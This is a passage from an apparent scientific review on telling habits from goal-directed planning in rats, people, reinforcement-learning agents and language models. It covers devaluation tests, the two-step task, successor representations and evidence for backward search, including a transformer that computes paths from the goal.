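In the shock experiment, participants pressed a foot pedal to protect each wrist. Once one wrist was safe, they cut their responses for it by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and the amount of training made no reliable difference. The noise experiment showed a hint of an effect in the middle group, but people with the most training were no less sensitive than those with the least. In New York, the longer training averaged 8,642 key presses per person, compared with 1,897 for the shorter, but had no detectable effect.

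De Wit and colleagues conclude that these tasks may be insensitive to how long people train. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, and many researchers had attributed this to overactive habits. But if long practice does not make healthy people do the same, weak goal-directed control becomes the more likely explanation.

The participants may also have formed habits but had time to override them during the test. They knew they were in an experiment and could see that a new phase had begun. Watson and colleagues describe a study by Hardwick and others in which people learned which key to press for each of four signals. Some practised only until they could do it reliably, and others did 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped two of the keys. People with long practice tended to press the old key when they had only 300 to 600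 milliseconds to prepare. With a little more time, they pressed the correct one.

This is good evidence that practice has a lasting effect that an unhurried test misses. But the experiment swapped keys rather than changing what an outcome was worth, so it does not support the claim that overtraining makes people insensitive to devaluation. Watson and colleagues add that practice strengthens the link between action and outcome as well as the link between signal and response, so there may be no reason to expect habit to prevail. A tester could try something similar with a language model by comparing its choices when it must answer at once with those it makes after writing out some reasoning.

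### Telling an artificial agent that an outcome is worthless

Researchers usually test a trained network with its weights (connection strengths) frozen, so its action depends only on its present input and any memory it carries. If neither contains information about what outcomes are worth, the tester cannot tell the agent that food has become worthless. The agent would keep choosing Left in the two-room example, but it would not have failed the devaluation test, because it never received the devaluation. An excellent planner with a fixed preference for food would also keep choosing Left.

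One solution is to unfreeze the weights and train the agent a little more, with food now bringing no reward and the doors out of reach. This is close to what happens to the rat. But a network uses the same weights for many computations, so the extra training may change what the agent does at the doors for reasons unrelated to food. To control for this, the tester can add a comparison like Adams and Dickinson's, giving an identical copy of the network the same amount of extra training with water made worthless instead. The tester then compares the two copies at the doors with all learning switched off.

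If the weights stay frozen, the tester has to change something else, and each possibility tests something slightly different.

#### Moving the goal object

In the best-known early experiments, researchers moved the object the agent was supposed to reach. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* were trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to a coin at its right-hand end. When the coin was moved, they tended to run past it to the end of the level. Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner likewise headed for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

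These experiments show which features of the scene control the agent's behaviour. They show that the agent was not simply pursuing the coin, but they cannot distinguish a goal of reaching the end of the level from a habit of moving right. An agent that does go to the moved coin is just as hard to classify, because it might have planned a route or it might approach any coin it sees, much as a pigeon pecks at a signal for food. Moving the coin also doesn't change its value, so this is not devaluation. Later tests, including grid-world tasks with a useless key, use objects in a similar way.

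#### Changing the goal input

Some agents receive their goal as part of the input, often as a written instruction, so a tester can change the goal and nothing else. On a shopping site's checkout page, for example, an agent told to buy now should place the order, while one told to revise its selection should return to the basket. An agent that responds only to the page will do the same thing both times.

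In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a large test on this principle. They used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and a small language model trained to imitate successful demonstrations. They took situations from 134 games that the model had not trained on and gave each situation two goals. In each of the 812 resulting pairs, the history and available actions were identical, and no action helped with both goals. A model solved a pair only if its top-ranked action was right for each goal. Random choice would solve 0.3% of pairs.

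The starting model solved 19.5% of the pairs. More than half of its errors were what Guo and colleagues call *habitual errors*, in which it chose an action that was right for the other goal. This is better evidence of habit than a failure to change alone, because a confused agent would more often choose an action that suited neither goal. The starting model chose the other goal's actions in almost one decision in four, compared with roughly one in twenty for random choice, as estimated from the 0.3% figure.

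Scoring the goals in pairs also helps expose an agent that ignores the goal. If it always picks an action that suits one of the two goals, it is right half the time but solves no pairs. The starting model got 55.4% of single decisions right but solved only 19.5% of pairs, so the single-decision score makes the problem look much less serious.

Guo and colleagues then compared several kinds of further training. Their method, EVOKE, takes situations the model has encountered, adds alternative goals, and trains the model to rank the same actions differently under each goal. The figures below combine their reported results with the differences they give between models.

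| Training | Unseen games solved | Goal pairs solved | Habitual errors, as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting model) | 60.4% | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Ranking actions under the original goals | 85.9% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Imitation with alternative goals added | 84.3% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| Ranking with alternative goals added (EVOKE) | 91.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% |

The second row gives a reason not to infer goal-directed action from good performance alone. Ranking actions under the original goals raised the share of games solved by about 25 percentage points, while the share of correct single decisions in the goal pairs stayed at 55.4%. The model also took fewer invalid actions, but it got no better at choosing the action that suited its goal.

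The model trained with EVOKE makes far fewer habitual errors, but it still fails more than half of the pairs. Each failed pair contains at least one wrong decision, so habitual errors can account for only about a quarter of its mistakes. These results don't fully support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that EVOKE makes the model decide by the goal rather than by habit.

An agent could get a perfect score without planning if it had a separate habit for each combination of situation and goal. In the two rooms, it could store "food, go Left" and "water, go Right" without representing where either door leads. Testing on unseen games makes pure memory less likely, but household tasks are repetitive, and a rule such as "if the goal mentions something hot, take it to the microwave" would work in many new kitchens.

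Guo and colleagues checked whether the model had the knowledge it needed to do better. Linear probes on the model's activations predicted an action's consequences before the action took place, with over 97% accuracy in cases where the action's wording alone did not reveal them. This was true even before any training on ALFWorld, so the starting model's errors probably did not come from ignorance of what actions do. The probe results do not show that the improved model uses this knowledge when it chooses an action.

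#### Giving the news in context

A tester can also tell a language model in writing that an outcome has become worthless. Experiments on people often do this, and Gillan and colleagues' experiment is a good one to copy. They had 90 people play for gold and silver coins worth 25 cents each, and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the players read on a screen that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn nothing. The game continued with the results hidden, and anyone who kept playing for the worthless coins wasted a cent each time.

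Tests of artificial agents can copy two details of this design. The experimenters hid the results for four trials before announcing that the container was full, so that they would not mistake a reaction to the missing results for a reaction to the news. After the announcement, they gave participants four seconds to pick up coins of either colour from the screen. Participants who had missed the news would take both colours, so anyone who left the worthless coins but then paid to play for them had understood the news and failed to use it. An artificial agent needs the same check, such as a direct choice between food and water before it returns to the doors.

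Gillan and colleagues also found that people who were more sensitive to devaluation had made more use of the game's structure in their earlier choices. Their tendency to repeat choices that had just been rewarded did not predict sensitivity. This supports the view that devaluation tests measure how much people, at least, use a model of what leads to what.

With a language model, the wording of the news needs care. "Food is now worthless" leaves the agent to work out what this means for the doors, while "don't go Left" only tests whether it follows instructions. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that the human writing used to train such a model includes descriptions of how people behave in psychological experiments. The model could therefore respond as those descriptions would predict, without having the process the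 experiment is supposed to detect. They suggest comparing a trained agent with a *told copy*, which has not had the training but reads a description of it. If both respond the same way, the result may reflect only what the description suggests.

#### Editing the goal inside the network

The remaining option is to find where the network represents an outcome's worth and change the activations there. This works with frozen weights, and the agent doesn't have to interpret a message. It tests whether that representation controls the agent's choice.

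It is hard to know whether the edited representation encodes the food's worth. If the tester weakens a representation of "go Left" by mistake, even an agent with a fixed response may turn Right. Repeating the same edit with the food behind the right-hand door helps distinguish the two cases. Lowering the food's worth should now send the agent Left, while weakening "go Left" should not.

#### A full devaluation design that nobody has run

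Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment on compulsive behaviour that combines several of these ideas. It addresses the ambiguity that Gillan and colleagues identified between a strong habit and weak goal-directed control. Two identical copies of an agent would learn by reward which response to give to each cue, one trained briefly and the other at length. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the copies that it is now worthless. The copies would get no feedback during the test.

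They would then test whether insensitivity depends on the length of training, whether the agent can still predict which outcome each response earns, and whether silencing the network's pathway from cue to response restores sensitivity. If habits are too strong, only the copy with long training should keep responding for the worthless outcome. That copy should still predict what each response earns, and silencing the pathway should make it sensitive again, much as inactivating part of the cortex did in overtrained rats. If goal-directed control is weak, both copies should keep responding and predict the outcomes poorly, and silencing the pathway should not make them sensitive.

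Schulz and Scheuber say they have not run this experiment, so it provides no evidence yet about how any agent behaves. They give the most weight to the silencing test, because the agent's input stays the same and text it has read about habits cannot explain a change in its behavior. The test requires a network whose habit pathway can be separated from the rest, which they acknowledge current architectures rarely allow.

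## Tests that change where actions lead

An agent with a successor representation can pass a devaluation test without being able to work out a new route. To test for that ability, an experimenter has to change where actions lead. The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues did this with rats in mazes. They opened a shortcut or blocked the usual path to see whether the rats would find the best available route. In their related *latent learning* experiments, rats explored a maze without food. The experimenters then added food to see whether the rats could already find their way to it.

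Success at latent learning is evidence against cached values, which all stay at zero in a maze without rewards. An agent with a successor representation does much better, because it can learn which places follow which without any reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses such an agent to model latent learning. A blocked path is harder for this agent, because it still predicts that it will move along that path. But only the first choices after an agent discovers the block are good evidence, because after that even cached values begin to adjust.

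A rat can also find many shortcuts by heading towards the goal, without knowing how the paths connect. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, built a maze to tell this strategy apart from route planning. Removable walkways connect 36 towers in a six-by-six grid. A light on one tower shows a thirsty mouse where to find water, and after each drink another randomly chosen tower lights up. The most useful choices are those where the straight line to the goal and the shortest path point in different directions. The researchers generated 170,000 layouts by computer and picked two that were good for producing such choices.

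Eight mice learned four layouts in turn. They chose the shortest path at these points more often than chance in their first session on each of the two computer-generated layouts. In a statistical model of all the choices, the layout of the walkways had a strong influence and the straight-line direction had a weaker one.

A mouse could do this from habit by storing a separate set of cached values for every goal. But the maze has 1,260 combinations of start and goal, and nothing the mouse learned about one goal would help it with another. Mice that learned this way would probably not have done so well in a first session of about 45 minutes, so Pereira and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely. They don't conclude that the mice search, however. A mouse might instead store how far apart places are and step to whichever neighbouring tower is nearest the goal. They suggest extending the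 experiment by adding or removing one walkway each session, which would test this with a long series of shortcuts and detours.

### The two-step task

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the *two-step task*, in which actions occasionally lead to an unusual place, so one person can make many informative choices. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) describes a version set in space. The player first chooses between two spaceships. Ship 1 flies to planet X 70% of the time and to planet Y 30% of the time, and Ship 2 does the reverse. These probabilities never change. Each planet has two aliens, and the player chooses one to trade with. Each alien gives treasure with its own probability, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

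Suppose all values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The player takes Ship 1, lands on planet Y by a rare transition, and gets treasure worth 1. A learner with cached values credits the treasure to the ship it took:

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

Ship 2 is still worth 0.5, so this learner takes Ship 1 again. (It passes the reward straight back to the first choice. The Q-learning rule from the two-room example would raise only the alien's value on this trip, and Ship 1's value on a later one.)

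An agent that uses a model raises the value of the alien to 0.75. A planet is worth as much as its best alien, so Y is now worth 0.75 and X is still worth 0.5. The agent then values each ship by where it is likely to go:

Ship 1: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Ship 2: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to Ship 2, which is the better way back to Y. The table gives the four possible results of taking Ship 1, with one alien per planet to keep the arithmetic simple.

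| Result of taking Ship 1 | Cached values, Ship 1 and Ship 2 | Next choice | Model-based values, Ship 1 and Ship 2 | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | 0.75 and 0.5 | Ship 1 | 0.675 and 0.575 | Ship 1 |
| Usual planet, nothing | 0.25 and 0.5 | Ship 2 | 0.325 and 0.425 | Ship 2 |
| Unusual planet, treasure | 0.75 and 0.5 | Ship 1 | 0.575 and 0.675 | Ship 2 |
| Unusual planet, nothing | 0.25 and 0.5 | Ship 2 | 0.425 and 0.325 | Ship 1 |

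Researchers measure how often a player repeats the first choice in each of these cases. With cached values, only the treasure matters. With a model, the effect of treasure reverses after a rare transition. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, report that people show a mixture of the two patterns, which researchers usually describe with a weight w:

value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × cached value

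In the worked trial, the two ships tie when w is about 0.71. A player who gives the model half the weight (w = 0.5) would still tend to repeat Ship 1, so researchers estimate w from many trials covering all the cases.

The original task can't distinguish search from a successor representation. An agent that has stored that Ship 1 leads to X 70% of the time and to Y 30% can multiply those numbers by the planets' current values and get the same answers as an agent that searches.

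### How an agent can pass without planning

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated agents that had no model of where their actions lead and found several ways for them to look like planners. In terms of the space story, their simplified task has one alien on each planet, and the ships reach their usual planets 80% of the time. One planet gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two planets occasionally swap reward rates.

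In this version, even a simple cached-value learner was less likely to repeat a choice when treasure followed a rare transition than when it followed a common one. The difference comes from its preferences before the trip. If it takes both ships equally often, four out of five treasures after common transitions come from taking the better ship, compared with one out of five after rare transitions. On average, the learner already has a stronger preference for the ship it takes when that ship is the better one, so it is more likely to take it again. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the statistical analysis can correct for this by including whether each choice was the better one.

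Two other strategies pass even with the correction. One treats the last trial as a cue and learns from reward which ship to take after each outcome (treasure or nothing, on X or Y). After enough practice, treasure on Y triggers the choice of Ship 2. The other strategy estimates which planet is currently better and has a fixed response for each. Neither is goal-directed by the definition used here, because neither represents where a ship leads. Both earn more than the simple cached-value learner, so extended training on reward could easily produce them.

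In the original task, an agent that plans earns almost no more than one that doesn't. If the best alien on X gives treasure 60% of the time and the best on Y 50%, taking Ship 1 brings treasure on 57% of trips and Ship 2 on 53%. Always choosing the better ship yields only four more treasures per hundred trips than always choosing the worse one. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best cached-value learner won treasure on 55.8% of trials and the best model-based agent on 55.7%. In the simplified task, the figures were 59.4% and 64.9%.

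Kool and colleagues simulated the original task across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness, and relying more on the model didn't noticeably increase reward at any setting. They then designed a version in which planning earns more reward, and people relied on planning more. So an agent that doesn't plan in the original task may still be able to plan. Training a network on the original task would also be a poor way to test whether reward can teach it to plan.

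### Reversing the transitions

The cue strategy works only while each ship keeps its usual destination. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, made this strategy unreliable in a version of the task for mice by changing where actions led. A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, which lit up a port on the left or right where it might get water. At first the top port might lead to the left 80% of the time. After a reversal it led to the right 80% of the time, so a mouse that still responded to water on the left by choosing the top port would usually end up at the right-hand port instead.

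The 17 mice completed over 230,000 trials. They adjusted slightly faster to reversed transitions (time constant 17.6 trials) than to reversed rewards (22.7 trials). Behaviour was radically different in a version of the task with fixed transitions, which suggests that fixed transitions lead to a different strategy.

Reversals also change the signs of planning in the data. An agent that is still learning the transitions tends to repeat a choice after a common transition, even without a reward, because the transition confirms that the choice leads where the agent expected. The classic sign of planning, that the effect of reward depends on the transition, becomes weaker. In the mice, this sign was undetectable on the next trial, but they were more likely to repeat a choice after a common transition. A tester who looked only for the classic sign on that trial would have missed this evidence. The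 model that best fitted the mice's choices combined planning, cached values, forgetting and a tendency to repeat actions.

The mouse task has only six combinations of rewards and transitions, so with long practice an animal could still learn to recognise each one and store a response to it. Pereira and colleagues raise this concern about two-step tasks for animals, and report that some of their team have seen direct evidence of mice inferring the current state of such a task. This is one reason their maze changes the goal on every trial. The risk is greater for an artificial agent, which may train for millions of trials.

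### Tools that apes and ravens save for later

Some of the best-known evidence for planning in animals comes from tests in which they choose a tool now and use it later. In a 2006 study by Mulcahy and Call, orangutans and bonobos learned to use a tube or a hook to get food from an apparatus. They then chose between the working tool and three useless objects without access to the apparatus. They went to another room and came back one hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment. If they had taken the tool, they could then use it. Kabadayi and Osvath ran a similar test in 2017 with ravens, which learned to use a stone as a tool and to exchange a bottle cap for food.

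Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a learner that does no search. It stores v, the value of doing something on seeing a particular object or scene, and w, the value of seeing that object or scene at all. When action B in situation S leads to situation S′, both values change:

new v(S, B) = v(S, B) + α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B) ]

new w(S) = w(S) + β [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

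Here u is an inborn value, such as the value of food, and α and β are learning rates. The second equation lets a sight that comes before food become rewarding in itself, as a click does for an animal whose trainers have often fed it after clicking.

Suppose both rates are 0.5, food is worth 1 and everything else starts at 0. The first time the ape takes the tube and uses it to get food, the value of seeing the apparatus rises to 0.5. The second time, taking the tube leads to a sight that already has value, so the value of taking it rises to 0.25, and the third time it rises to 0.5. The useless objects stay at 0. The apes had at least eleven training trials with the tube, so this learner would clearly prefer it by the start of the test. The equations don't depend on how long the ape waits before using the tube.

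The simulations reproduced the main patterns within and between the two studies. Lind concludes that associative learning could completely account for the results, but this doesn't show that it does. The planning interpretation is hard to support because the animals had already learned to use the tools, which kept working as before. A harder test would let an ape learn that tubes no longer work and hooks do, without letting it take either from the choice table, and then offer it both; Lind's simulated learner would still take the tube.

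### Exposing a successor representation

Changing rewards and changing transitions in the same experiment can reveal a successor representation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. For example, pictures 1, 3 and 5 might lead to 10 points, and pictures 2, 4 and 6 to 1 point. In the next phase the sequences begin with the second picture, so participants never see pictures 1 and 2. One of two changes then takes place:

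- Reward change: pictures 3 and 5 now lead to 1 point, and pictures 4 and 6 to 10 points.
- Transition change: picture 3 now leads to picture 6 and 1 point, and picture 4 to picture 5 and 10 points.

Finally, participants choose between pictures 1 and 2. Picture 2 is now the right answer in both conditions. As in the two-room example, cached values give the wrong answer in both conditions, while a successor representation gives the wrong answer only after the transition change, because it still predicts that picture 5 will follow picture 1.

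In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites these results as evidence that people have difficulty when transitions change, and quotes the team's description of this difficulty as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Many human choices that look like planning may therefore rely partly on stored predictions.

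People who plan but learn transitions more slowly than rewards would show a similar difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates this possibility and compares the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers with those of several simulated agents. One agent plans with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions, while others use successor representations.

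A third condition, policy revaluation, can help separate these explanations. The tester leaves the transitions unchanged but puts a large reward somewhere the agent used to avoid. An agent that learns transitions slowly has nothing new to learn about them, so it should find the reward. An agent that uses a successor representation may miss it, as in Jensen's maze example. *Rigid reduced successor representation* reports that people also had difficulty with this condition, which favours stored predictions over slow learning of transitions as the explanation.

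An agent that looks only one step ahead would pass both conditions of the picture test, a weakness the test shares with the two-room example. Longer sequences, with relearning that begins several pictures after the start, would make it harder for such an agent to pass.

### A recurrent network on the two-step task

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a two-step task to a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next in its activations. They trained it with a model-free method on many episodes of ten trials. In terms of the space story, the ships reached their usual planets 75% of the time. One planet paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which planet paid more varied at random between episodes. The network also received its last action and reward as input, so it could adapt within an episode even after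 the researchers froze its weights.

The choices made by Wang and colleagues' network showed the full model-based pattern, and performance fell to chance when the researchers withheld the reward input. But this is weak evidence that the network plans. The transitions were the same in every episode, so the network only needed to work out which planet was giving rewards and apply a fixed response, like the second strategy that Akam and colleagues described. Wang and colleagues cite that work and suspect their network does something similar. They add that more varied training might produce real planning, since earlier recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard planning method. Varying the transitions between episodes would be a natural follow-up.

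### Language models on the two-step task

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a written form of the space version of the two-step task, in 200 runs of 20 rounds each. GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same ship again after a rare transition led to treasure, and more likely to after a rare transition led to none. They took this as a sign of model-based learning. But GPT-3 also gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions on a standard test of reflection and did badly on a causal reasoning task, so the two-step result did not reflect a general habit of careful thought.

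*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models and found that larger ones were more model-based. GPT-4 scored well above the human average. The study also tested five models with prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Asking them to break the problem into steps raised the model-based score by 65% on average, and asking them to first think about the general principles raised it by 119%. We should expect this improvement if the models use the written reasoning to combine flight probabilities with planet values, but writing out the reasoning would also help a model recall what it has read about the task.

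The newest results, in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), measure how well language models predict people's choices in the task. The paper compares several general models with Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 experiments. The general models had no such training but could look up a description of the task's reward structure. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each human choice, so lower is better and guessing scores 0.693.

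| Model | Average score per choice |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.58 |
| Standard mixture of planning and cached values | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 |

A score of 0.51 means the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 60%, and 0.55 means about 58%. The comparison is approximate because Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the general models' probabilities from 150 sampled answers per choice, but took Centaur's directly from the model. When they removed the current trial's reward from the information the models could look up, the scores rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the score from guessing.

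None of these scores measures planning. People mix planning with cached values, so a perfect planner would predict their choices badly, and a model could predict them well by imitating the mixture. Da Pelo and colleagues likewise warn against inferring a human-like process from human-like choices. They also classify Centaur as having no explicit mechanism for model-based evaluation, since it produces each choice in a single pass through the network. That isn't enough evidence, because a network can represent transitions in its activations without a separate component for them, and they didn't look inside Centaur to check. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared.

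### Whether a language model already knows the task

The two-step task has appeared in scientific papers since 2011, so a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of it. Binz and Schulz worried that GPT-3 might likewise have been trained on famous written puzzles, some of which it answered well until they changed small details. They turned to tasks like the two-step task partly because a program generates each trial afresh. Coda-Forno and colleagues also argue that generated problems make it hard for a model to benefit from earlier exposure to the test.

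This protects against memorised answers to particular trials, but the task's structure stays the same. A model that has read about the task may have learned that a planner switches after a rare transition that led to treasure. It can then follow that rule whatever the drifting probabilities are, much as another agent might use the last trial as a cue, except that the model learned its rule from text. Changing the story doesn't help much, because the structure can stay the same. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when its developers replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, but the carpets worked just like the ships.

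A better check is to change the structure so that the familiar rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose Ship 1 still flies to X 70% of the time, but Ship 2 now flies to X 90% of the time. All values start at 0.5 again, and the agent takes Ship 1 to X and finds treasure. X is now worth 0.75, so an agent that uses the transitions computes:

Ship 1: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

Ship 2: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.725

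A planning agent switches to Ship 2. The familiar rule favors Ship 1 because treasure followed a common transition, and cached values favor it too. A tester could state the flight probabilities in the prompt and change them between trips, which would leave the model little chance to learn a new rule by trial and error.

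## Tests of whether the search starts from the goal

An agent that adjusts at once to new flight probabilities is evidently using them, but it could be searching forward from the ships or backward from the best alien. Both searches pick the same ship, so a tester needs other evidence to tell them apart. The main kinds of evidence are how hard the agent finds problems of different shapes, how it reacts to a reminder of an outcome, and the order in which the steps of a route appear inside it.

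### When each direction is cheaper

Suppose an agent stands at the root of a tree that splits into three branches at each of six levels, and food lies at one of the tips. A forward search may have to visit every node below the root:

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092

Each node has only one parent, so an agent that knows where the food is can trace the route back to the root in six steps. A forward search that stops when it finds the food will visit hundreds of the 1,092 nodes on average.

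The advantage reverses if we turn the tree round, so the agent starts at one of the 729 tips and every path leads to a single goal. Forward search now takes six steps, while backward search may visit 1,092 nodes. If there are three options at every step in both directions, searching from both ends visits the fewest nodes. The two searches meet after three levels each, so each covers 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 nodes, or 78 in total. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied seems to extend its paths from both ends.

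Backward search also needs a known goal. If all 729 tips hold different rewards and the agent doesn't know which is best, it has to compare them before it can start searching. Afsardeir and Keramati (2018), in *Behavioral Signatures of Backward Planning in Animals*, therefore expect backward search to help mainly where very few places are worth reaching.

These rules apply to finding a route. A different rule applies when an agent works backward to update its cached values. In *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020) simulated agents that used a model to spread newly learned values to other states. Working backward did better when many states led into a few, because one discovery could correct the values of many earlier states at once. In a search for a route, working backward through so many earlier states would take a lot of computation.

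A tester can vary the number of branches near the start and near the goal while keeping the route the same length. Extra branches should hinder a forward search more when they are near the start, and a backward search more when they are near the goal.

Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, made a comparison of this kind by asking the language model GPT-4o to write out the shortest path through a network of numbered nodes, starting from either end. It generally did better in the direction where a standard search algorithm needed fewer steps, but it was bad at writing plans in reverse. On one set of problems with one-way links, it succeeded 62.5% of the time forward and 29.0% backward. When it first reversed every link and then planned forward from the goal, it succeeded 67.0% of the time. Doing better where fewer search steps are needed is weak evidence of search,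 because a problem with fewer branches is also easier to guess.

### Cues that bring an outcome to mind

Some of the behavioural evidence for backward search in animals comes from *outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*. Suppose a rat learns that a tone comes before pellets and a light comes before sugar solution. Separately, it learns that the left lever earns pellets and the right lever earns sugar solution. In the test, the levers deliver nothing, but the rat presses the left lever more when the tone sounds and the right lever more when the light comes on. The tone and the levers never occurred together in training, so the rat cannot have learned a direct link between them.

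Afsardeir and Keramati suggest that the tone reminds the rat of pellets and starts a search back from them, through the food tray to the left lever. A forward search of limited depth would often stop before it reached the food, so the reminder would make little difference. The researchers simulated agents that searched forward, backward or in both directions and had to approach a lever, press it, approach the tray and eat. Only the agents that searched backward or in both directions reproduced the effect.

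They explain the *differential-outcome effect* in much the same way. An animal learning to make one response to a tone and another to a light learns more accurately if each correct response always earns its own kind of food than if the food is chosen at random. When each response has its own food, the tone brings one food to mind, and a search back from that food passes its full value, say 10, to the correct response. With random foods, each food follows the correct response only half the time, so the search passes back only 5 and the choice is less reliable.

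Both effects have a simpler explanation. During training, a rat may often think of pellets just before it presses the left lever, and so form a direct link from the thought of pellets to that press. The tone then triggers the thought, which triggers the press, without any search. Afsardeir and Keramati regard their model as a formal version of an earlier theory that includes such links. Telling a search from a single link would require several separately learned steps between the lever and the food.

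Another rival account is that the tone signals that pellets are available now, so pressing for them seems more worthwhile to the rat. This explains the basic effect but does not easily explain a result Laurent and Balleine reported in 2015. They taught rats that one signal meant a particular food was coming, but that the same signal combined with a second meant it was not. The combined signals made the rats work harder for the *other* food. Afsardeir and Keramati reproduced this, but only by assuming that a third of the backward searches start from the wrong food.

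The transfer effect survives outcome devaluation, which is the most serious problem for the backward-search account. A tone that signals pellets still increases pressing for pellets after the experimenters have made the pellets unpleasant. A search back from a worthless food would assign no value to pressing the lever, and Afsardeir and Keramati acknowledge that their model cannot explain the result. A direct link from the thought of pellets to the press does explain it. If that link causes the extra pressing, the pressing is a habit by the definition used here, even though the thought of the outcome triggers it.

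Brain recordings give more direct evidence about the order of the search. Place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, sometimes fire in reverse order while a rat rests, as if it were retracing its route. This shows that the brain can retrieve a route backward, but the rat may be updating stored values rather than choosing where to go. Afsardeir and Keramati predict that when a rat hesitates at a junction, the cells will fire in sequence from the goal back towards the rat.

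### People who switch direction

The best behavioural evidence comes from people. Sharp and Eldar (2024), in *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction*, ran six preregistered experiments with 1,299 participants. The participants learned which emojis tended to follow which. Then, without feedback, they chose the starting emoji or actions most likely to lead to a rewarded one. Some versions had more possible later emojis than earlier ones, so backward prediction took less computation than forward prediction. Other versions reversed the ratio, which favoured forward prediction.

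To detect whether people predict forward or backward, Sharp and Eldar varied how often each starting emoji appeared during learning. Suppose a trident starts 80 trials and leads to the prize on 30% of them, while an umbrella starts 20 trials and leads to it on 60%. Someone who predicts forward compares 30% with 60% and correctly chooses the umbrella. Someone who predicts backward considers which emoji came before the prize more often. The trident did so 24 times and the umbrella 12 times, so this person chooses the trident, a mistake that shows they predicted backward.

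People's choices fitted backward prediction when there were more possible later emojis, and forward prediction when there were more earlier ones. A preference for the more familiar emoji could produce the same mistake, but it would not by itself explain why people switched. *Why people predict backward or forward*, an article about the study, points out that if a person predicted backward and then corrected for how often each emoji appeared, their choices would look exactly like forward prediction. The experiments are therefore better at detecting uncorrected backward prediction than at ruling out backward prediction altogether.

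These results also do not show that people search. Sharp and Eldar model backward prediction with a *predecessor representation*, a stored record of which states tend to come before each state. It is the reverse of the successor representation, which records which states tend to come after, and an agent can use either one without working out a route step by step.

### A network that climbs from the goal

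In an artificial network, researchers can look directly for the steps of the search. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case. A *transformer* is the kind of network behind most language models. It keeps activations for each token in its input and updates them layer by layer, and its *attention heads* copy information from one token's position to another's.

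Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer. Its input listed the links in a tree of 16 nodes, then the goal, which was one of the leaves, and then the root. It had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. There are far too many possible trees for it to have memorised them.

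Suppose the correct path is R → A → B → C → G, where R is the root and G is the goal. The network has to write A first. It works out this step as follows:

| Layer | What the attention head does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Combines the two ends of each link in one position, and copies G to the final position, where the network will produce its answer |
| 2 | Finds the link that ends in G and copies its other end, C, to the final position |
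| 3 | Finds the link that ends in C and copies B |
| 4 | Finds the link that ends in B and copies A |
| 5 | Finds the link that ends in A and copies R |
| 6 | Stops climbing, because the route has reached R |

The final position now holds a route from the goal to the root, and the network writes A. The network computed the path backward from the goal, even though it writes the path forward from the root.

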